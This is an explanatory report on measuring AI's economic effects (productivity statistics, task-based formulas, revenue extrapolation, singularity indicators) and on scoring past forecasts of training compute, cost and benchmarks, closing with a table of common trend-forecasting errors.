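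A company that buys AI servers can raise its output per hour simply because its workers have more equipment. That gain appears in the first row even if the company uses the servers no more efficiently than its old machines.

Both measures come out late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually publishes labour productivity about five weeks after a quarter ends and annual TFP the following March, then revises both as better data arrive. In December 2025, for example, new figures for output and hours raised its estimate of TFP growth in 2024 by 0.2 percentage points, according to its *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025).

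Revisions change quarterly figures more. Labour productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours, so an error in output growth causes a similar error in productivity growth. The Bureau first estimated that productivity grew 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that within weeks the Bureau cut its estimate of output growth from 2.6% to 1.5%, and its estimate of productivity growth fell to 1.8%. These rates are annualised, meaning they show growth over a year at that quarter's pace, which also makes errors about four times as large.

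### Share of tasks times cost saving

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, forecasts the effect of AI by adding up savings on individual tasks:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Each task counts in proportion to its share of the economy. In the version he circulated in 2024, Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks. He assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested savings of 27% on labour, which makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. The result is

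4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times as much, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. They used larger estimates of the share of tasks exposed to AI, the fraction worth automating and the saving on each task. For example, 50% of tasks exposed, half of those worth automating and a saving of 27% would give their median, since the gain comes to 6.75% over ten years.

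In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth for the ten years after companies widely adopted it. Its economists estimated that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. At Acemoglu's average saving of 14.4%, a quarter of all tasks would add only 3.6% over the decade. Reaching 15%, or 1.5 points a year for ten years, would require an average saving of 60%. However, labour productivity can also rise through extra capital, and Goldman's forecast assumes that most workers displaced by AI find other productive jobs.

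The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula leaves out AI's effect on research. Making tasks cheaper raises the level of productivity once, but faster research could raise its growth rate. The post argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could use deep learning to make advances. US TFP has grown about 1% a year since 2019, so doubling that rate would add about one percentage point a year, around fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate. His formula may therefore be reasonable for early chatbots, but it is a poor upper limit for systems that can do research.

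### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau's estimates for US businesses outside farming vary widely from quarter to quarter:

| Quarter | First estimate, annualised | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | – |

The later estimates can change again. Quartz (2026) reported the cut to 0.3% in June, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the last two rows. Comparisons with the same quarter a year earlier are steadier. On that basis, productivity rose 1.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and 2.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau's November revision puts full-year growth at 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for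 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

Some economists already see a large AI effect. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was making a large contribution. But that industry also sells AI and the equipment to run it, so its output could boom before its customers become more productive.

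Brynjolfsson made his claim before the Bureau had published its full-year figure for 2025. Productivity growth that year was 2.3%, well above the 2007–2019 average of 1.5% but slower than in 2024. Growth has averaged 2.2% since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of the improvement.

The timing also fits the claim poorly, because productivity growth slowed as generative AI use spread. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day, so the effect could be larger later.

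Indeed Hiring Lab notes that businesses increased their software investment by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, yet TFP growth fell in 2025. This suggests that extra capital accounts for part of the recent gains in output per hour. It doesn't rule out an AI contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point, which would be smaller than many of the Bureau's revisions.

### The productivity J-curve

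Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a reason a useful technology might at first appear to lower productivity. Companies have to train staff, reorganise work and prepare data before they benefit from it. Statisticians count the hours spent on this as an input, but they don't count most of the resulting knowledge as output. Measured productivity therefore dips and later rises steeply, in a J-shaped curve.

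Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of goods. One year, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the company around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company has gained something worth ten units. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 108 units. Measured productivity rises by 20% because output has gone from 90 to 108, but the real improvement since the start is 8%.

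The headline of Ma's article describes the US economy as moving into the curve's "harvest phase". The example shows why rising productivity is weak evidence for this. Measured productivity rises in a harvest phase partly because companies stop investing, but companies are still spending heavily on AI. If uncounted investment is rising along with that spending, it should still be holding measured productivity down.

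Forecasters can also use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing productivity figure. To test it, they would have to measure the uncounted investment or state in advance when the gains should appear. Statisticians already count software and research as capital, so only uncounted investment, such as training and reorganisation, can explain the dip in measured productivity.

### From lines of code to software people use

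Software development is one of the first industries in which researchers can follow AI's gains from a single task to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. These are the combined effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

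| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human work is 0.25. An elasticity below 1 means more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the bottleneck formula from the section on economic growth, 0.25 corresponds to a = −3. If AI and people have equal weights, doubling AI's output alone raises the final output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

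Gains shrink again between release and use. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces in the study, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where some of the largest benefits could be.

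*Who is using AI to code?* (2025), an earlier study, found much smaller gains even in coding activity. It estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States, while code contributions rose only 3.6%. Its data largely predate the autonomous agents in Demirer and colleagues' study, so better tools may explain part of the difference. Neither study assigned tools at random, so developers may have adopted AI just when they were about to work more. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out, and found no such effect for coding tools without AI.

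These results are a reason to use the saving on a finished product, rather than on one task, in Acemoglu's formula. A forecaster who took the 180% rise in commits as the gain in software output would overestimate the rise in releases sixfold.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, whose data on computing costs appeared earlier, proposed a broader check in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021). He asked whether US data showed signs that information technology would soon cause runaway growth, and defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year.

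In his model, everything depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. If effective capital, meaning capital adjusted for its quality, grows faster than labour, then the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows at the rate

(σ − 1)/σ × (growth of effective capital − growth of labour).

With σ = 1.25 and effective capital per worker growing 10% a year, the ratio rises by 2% a year. Capital gradually takes over production, and since the economy can produce more capital, growth accelerates. With σ = 0.8, the ratio falls by 2.5% a year and labour becomes the bottleneck. In Nordhaus's simulation with σ = 1.25, growth becomes extreme only after about 70 years.

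His six tests gave these results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Near 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Ever faster rise in capital per unit of output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
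| Rising share of information capital | A rise, mainly in software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains appearing outside the technology industry | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus considered the two positive results weak. His model suggested that growth would pass 20% a year when capital received 80% of income, which would happen around 2100 at the recent rate. More recent data barely change this date. The Tribune reported that labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest since records began in 1947. If capital receives the other 47% and gains 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2096. However, linear extrapolation is unreliable here because the process accelerates in Nordhaus's model.

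*Tracking the economic singularity*, by Brynjolfsson's group at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates the tests. In July 2026, two of its 12 indicators gave strong evidence of transformation: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Growth in output, labour productivity and TFP looked normal. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

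The Lab compares each indicator's current value with values simulated from data up to 2019 and centred on the trend's 2010 level. A value in the top 5% counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. An old trend can therefore count as evidence just by continuing, and the Lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical rise. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would probably be in the top 20% by chance. Six actually are, but several of them measure similar kinds of investment, so they are not six independent signs.

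The Lab kept only three of Nordhaus's tests. It dropped two because it couldn't get timely, consistent estimates, and another because it was unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but the Lab argues that it would fall in an automated economy because each unit of capital would eventually produce more. His negative result on this test, one of three, may therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

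### Extrapolating AI revenue

Revenue data are available sooner than productivity data and show what customers will pay for AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) compared OpenAI with large US companies of the past fifty years. OpenAI's annual revenue first exceeded $1 billion in 2023, and the company expected $13 billion in 2025. Only four other companies had grown from less than $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google.

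OpenAI then projected $100 billion in revenue for 2028. Epoch found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. The fastest US companies, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and China's ByteDance took five. Epoch concluded that OpenAI would probably fall short, but noted that its revenue was still tripling each year.

That conclusion may already be too pessimistic. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The projection had implied about $30 billion for all of 2026 and $60 billion for 2027. However, a report only six weeks earlier had given a figure of just over $40 billion. These figures are unaudited and often leaked.

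They also usually describe a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company's revenue triples steadily over a year, its run rate in December is about 65% higher than its revenue for that year. Comparing a fast-growing company's run rate with another company's annual revenue therefore makes the fast-growing company look larger than it is.

Some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolate AI revenue. The method is the same as for compute, except that the target is a level of revenue. This table starts from OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion and uses two illustrative targets, $1 trillion a year and $10 trillion a year (about 9% of world output).

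| Growth per year | Year revenue reaches $1 trillion | Year revenue reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3×, OpenAI's rate in 2025 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 2× | 2031 | 2035 |
| 1.3×, the median for Epoch's seven earlier companies | 2042 | 2050 |

The growth rate matters more than the target, and based on history, it will probably fall as the company gets larger. The target is also hard to justify, because an AI company could earn a trillion dollars without human-level AI by taking over advertising and shopping, and human-level AI could earn little if competition drove prices down.

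Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the planned spending of the five largest US technology companies makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. This figure reflects what the companies expect, so it isn't separate evidence for a forecaster who already relies on their predictions.

### What a missing productivity jump can refute

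Whether productivity data can test a forecast depends on the size of the predicted effect. Suppose annual growth varies by one percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI, each year's variation is independent, and the rate without AI is known. The average of n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points. An effect of e points a year exceeds two standard errors after

n = (2/e)² years.

Goldman's 1.5 points would be detectable after about two years, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 after about nine, and Acemoglu's 0.066 after more than 900. If growth stayed ordinary for a few years after companies had widely adopted AI, that would be strong evidence against Goldman's forecast, but it could not distinguish Acemoglu's from no effect.

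Ordinary growth is much weaker evidence about what AI systems can do. An AI system might write excellent software while companies still wait for people to review it. The data also can't rule out a later acceleration, because in some economic models growth rises sharply only after AI can replace nearly all labour.

Revenue helps to show when the absence of a jump in productivity would become surprising. For a rough estimate of OpenAI's potential market, Epoch AI assumed that the company could capture 10% of the value its products create. On that assumption, $13 billion of revenue corresponds to $130 billion of value, or 0.12% of world output, which is too little to notice in productivity statistics. At $1 trillion of revenue, the value would be $10 trillion, or about 9% of world output. Some of that value, such as the benefit people get from cheap or free services, would not appear in national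 accounts. But if productivity still hadn't risen, AI would probably be worth far less to customers than ten times what they paid.

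## Scoring past forecasts and spotting the common errors

Several forecasts of training runs, chip prices and AI abilities have now reached their target dates. A fair score uses the forecast as written, including its date, unit and exact quantity. For example, Cotra's 2020 report forecast the cost of the largest training run, dated by when the developer completes the run, and warned that publication would probably come later. Rose Hadshar quotes this caveat in a comparison of Cotra's inputs with other forecasts. Counting only published models would therefore score Cotra on something she didn't predict.

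### How to measure an error

For a growing quantity, a ratio measures the error better than a difference. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. A forecast of $100 million misses by $0.9 billion and a forecast of $10 billion misses by $9 billion, but each is wrong by a factor of ten. The logarithm treats them alike:

log error = log₁₀(outcome / forecast).

The log error is +1 for the low forecast and −1 for the high one. Training costs grow 3.5× a year, so a log error of +1 means that they reached the forecast level about 1.8 years early.

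Because compute is spending times FLOP per dollar, log errors add up:

log error in compute = log error in spending + log error in FLOP per dollar.

Two large errors can cancel and make a compute forecast accurate. These are errors about inputs, so forecasts of capability need a separate score.

It also helps to compare forecasters with simple rules, such as assuming no change or extending the current trend. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants failed to beat either rule on the 38 questions with known answers. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but also failed to beat trend extrapolation. The rules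 did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting compute.

### Three forecasts of the largest training run

Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted how much the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost. They also predicted the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor, which Hadshar converted into FLOP per dollar for comparison.

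The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, published the most recent of the three forecasts. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, started from GPT-4, which finished training in 2022 and which he put at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million. He assumed that compute doubles every 7 months and chip price-performance every 25.2 months. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the growth of cost:

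1/7 − 1/25.2 = 1/9.7, so cost doubles every 9.7 months.

His projections for 2024 were therefore

2.1 × 10^25 × 2^(24/7) = 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and

$50 million × 2^(24/9.7) = $280 million.

The outcomes are also estimates. For 2024, this table uses GPT-4.5, whose chips and training time imply 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP and a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. The table takes the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. For 2025, it uses Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and assumes that xAI got the same 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is what an H100 provides at 40% utilisation and a rental price of about $2.10 an hour.

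| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Estimated outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 | Cost of largest run | $1 billion | $740 million | −0.13 |
| | FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^17 | +0.23 |
| | Compute | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | +0.10 |
| Superforecasters, for 2024 | Cost of largest run | $35 million | $390 million | +1.05 |
| | FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^17 | −0.01 |
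| | Compute | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | +1.04 |
| Scharre, for 2024 | Cost of largest run | $280 million | $390 million | +0.15 |
| | FLOP per dollar | 8.2 × 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^17 | −0.08 |
| | Compute | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | +0.06 |

The superforecasters' compute and Scharre's FLOP per dollar are each calculated from the other two figures in the same forecast. The forecasts use dollars from different years, but adjusting for inflation would change the log errors by less than 0.1.

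### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's compute figure for 2025, made five years earlier, was only 20% below the estimate for Grok 4. Her errors on spending and price are less certain, because the table's cost for Grok 4 is its compute divided by an assumed FLOP per dollar. If owning the chips cost xAI half as much as renting them, Cotra overestimated spending 2.7-fold and underestimated FLOP per dollar 3.4-fold, but her compute figure is still only 20% too low.

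Her 2022 revision made the price forecast less accurate by raising her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly six times the estimate based on rental prices and almost three times the one based on ownership.

The growth rates she assumed from 2025 onwards look too slow so far:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | As growth per year | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | Doubles every 2 years | 1.41× | 3.5× |
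| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32× | 1.49× |
| Efficiency of training methods | Doubles every 2–3 years | 1.26–1.41× | About 3× |

The first two estimates are Epoch AI's, from November 2026. The gap in spending is much larger than the small gap in price-performance. Cotra's inputs put the cost of the largest training run in 2027 at $2 billion, while growth of 3.5× a year from $740 million in 2025 gives $9 billion. No published cost estimate is available for a 2026 run, so it is unclear which path spending is following.

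Cotra expected spending on the largest training runs to grow fast before 2025. She guessed that the largest unpublished run in 2020 had cost $2–8 million, so reaching the $1 billion she forecast for 2025 meant growth of 2.6× to 3.5× a year. She was right about the fast growth, but it's too early to score her forecast that it would then slow sharply.

Her largest error was probably in algorithmic progress, as Astral Codex Ten also found. Over five years, efficiency would improve 3.7-fold at her rate of about 30% a year, but 243-fold if it tripled every year, which would make her log error +1.8. The direction of her error is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain because estimates for language models differ widely.

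### The tournament's compute questions

The superforecasters forecast the price of compute almost exactly, so nearly all of the error in their compute forecast came from underestimating spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their median 95th percentile was $70 million. The bottom of GPT-4.5's cost range is nearly twice the $70 million figure. The lower estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, based on its test scores, would still imply a cost of about $94 million.

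Their longer forecasts did even worse. Between 2024 and 2050 they expected spending to double only every 8.4 years, which gives

$35 million × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ $300 million in 2050.

Grok 4 probably passed that level 25 years early. Hadshar found it striking that the tournament's forecasts already looked inaccurate in 2023, even though they came two years after Cotra's and were for an earlier date.

The forecasters did not know that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, at an estimated cost of $50 million, because OpenAI didn't announce the model until the following March. PaLM was one of the largest published models, and Scharre cites an estimate of $9 million for it. Epoch's 2023 cost study, published just after the tournament, found that costs grew 1.6× a year for large-scale models and 3.1× a year for all models. Extending PaLM's cost for two and a half years at those rates gives about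 $29 million and $150 million, respectively. The superforecasters' $35 million is therefore close to the slower trend's result. The faster trend would have reduced their error from a factor of 11 to less than 3.

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted how much training efficiency would improve on ImageNet. Their median forecast implies that the compute needed halves every 1.6 years. Scoring this against the 3× a year estimated for language models would be unfair, because the question was about images. Scharre cites two ImageNet studies, which found halving times of 16 months and about 9 months. Both imply faster improvement than the forecast, but they cover earlier years, so they don't establish whether the forecast was accurate.

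When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the chance that a developer could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The chance by 2100 was 60%, but the same superforecasters gave a median chance of only 2.75% that annual economic growth would exceed 15% by then. These are different targets, but the gap suggests that the superforecasters doubted Cotra's view of what compute would achieve even more than they doubted her inputs. *Who’s right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* notes that the tournament had no question about how much compute a transformative model needs, although the output of Cotra's model depends heavily on that amount.

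### The CNAS projection

Scharre's projections for 2024 fall well inside the ranges for GPT-4.5. But if the estimate from test scores is right, his compute figure was 3.6 times too high, a log error of −0.56. Without OpenAI's own numbers, we can't tell whether his forecast was excellent or only fair.

His method projects 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, about 1.5 times Grok 4's estimated total, which puts Grok 4 roughly four months behind the projection. For 2026 it projects 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which will be too high by a factor of five if Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026. For 2027 it projects 8 × 10^27 FLOP, at a cost of $3.6 billion. Reaching that from Grok 4 in two years would take 4× growth a year, slower than Epoch's current trend.

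Scharre calls these figures projections of existing trends rather than predictions. He also modeled a gradual slowdown in spending growth, so a critic shouldn't score the straight line as his only view. His main finding was that training compute could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that date has not arrived.

The shaded bands on his charts also show only part of the uncertainty. The compute band reflects a 95% interval of 5.7 to 8.6 months for the doubling time, which gives 2.6 × 10^27 to 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 2027. It doesn't include the uncertainty in GPT-4's own compute, which was about a factor of two either way, or any future shocks.

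### The grading of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress until the end of 2027, with enough numbers to compare against actual progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The pace can be converted into new dates. The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those periods become

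21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 32 / 0.65 = 49 months,

or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expects compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for that, it gets mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which was mostly on pace, so counting each prediction separately raises the grade. The AI Futures Project prefers categories because its main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of compute provides. That is sensible for a forecast of capability, but publishing only the combined grade would hide a good record on inputs.

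*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports a prediction that a leading company's newest public model would have used 10^27 FLOP by late 2025. Grok 4 used about half that, a log error of −0.3. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but the group stressed that it was extremely uncertain.

Some grades also depend on which version of a forecast is scored. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. But the project's original graph contained an error and showed faster growth, and actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on that graph. Scoring the forecast as published means using 0.66, though 1.04 is still useful for judging the model behind it.

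Graders can even disagree about the outcome. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The AI Futures Project gives the best actual score as 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which is only a fifth of the predicted gain from the starting score of 72%. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model 80% and calls the prediction remarkably close. A forecast of a test score should therefore specify how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use, because both can change the score.

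The project's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90%, with 75% as a working figure. The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the old one, because the project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. Some of the rise may come from those changes rather than from faster progress.

Extrapolating from a single pace is also risky. In the scenario, AI increasingly speeds up its own development, so most of the change comes late. Early progress at 75% of the forecast speed gives little evidence about whether the later acceleration will happen.

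### Benchmark and revenue forecasts

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on all four of the AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
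| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better but still gave these outcomes an average probability of only about 25%. All four results came from the same advances in language models, so they are not independent surprises. Participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

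Forecasters with more recent data did better over a shorter period. At the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
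| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |

The SWE-bench forecast shows how hard it is to forecast near the top of a scale. In Epoch's own runs, all models combined had solved only 87% of the problems. A single model would have needed to solve more than that to reach the forecast.

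The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the miss came from an old starting point. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, while a year-end figure would have been about $6.4 billion. In logarithms, the error splits into

log₁₀(6.4 / 4.7) + log₁₀(4.75 / 3.4) = 0.13 + 0.15 = 0.28.

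Forecasters expected growth of 3.4 from the old figure, while actual growth from the newer figure was 4.75. Up-to-date data would have eliminated nearly half of the error.

In an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in compute, according to a post on the Open Philanthropy website that gives its author's own view of the results. In 2022 the superforecasters underestimated both. Forecasters therefore can't correct their forecasts of inputs such as compute by always adjusting them in the same direction. The evidence that they underestimate benchmark progress is stronger, although the 2025 survey shows that they don't always do so.

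Experts and superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Accuracy on short-term questions may not help identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

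### Common errors and how to check for them

Many errors in trend forecasts are visible on the chart or in its labels:

| Error | How it shows in a chart | Check | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | The line covers only a few years or one product generation | Refit with earlier start dates and without the latest jump | Chip performance per dollar since 2023 |
| Selected points | The line runs through a handful of famous models | Choose models by a stated rule, then refit with each one left out | OpenAI's five flagship GPT models |
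| Missing closed models | Recent points are sparse, or the record stays flat | List the large models without estimates and add plausible ranges for them | GPT-4 during the 2022 tournament |
| Slope interval read as forecast range | A narrow wedge opens from a single starting point | Add uncertainty about the starting value and future shocks, then test the range on past data | Scharre's shaded bands |
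| Ignored budget | The line keeps rising with no cost marked on it | Calculate the cost for each future year and compare it with the largest plausible budget | OpenAI's 2018 compute trend |
| Input taken for outcome | The axis shows FLOP or dollars, but the labels name abilities | Plot capability separately and see whether it follows the input | Grok 4 and Carey's 18-year brain simulation |
| Saturated measure | Scores bunch together near the top | Find the highest achievable score, then use a harder test or a combined index | SWE-bench Verified in the 2025 survey |
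| Arbitrary target | The trend crosses a single horizontal line with no range around it | Move the target tenfold in each direction and recalculate the date | Moravec's $1,000 brain |
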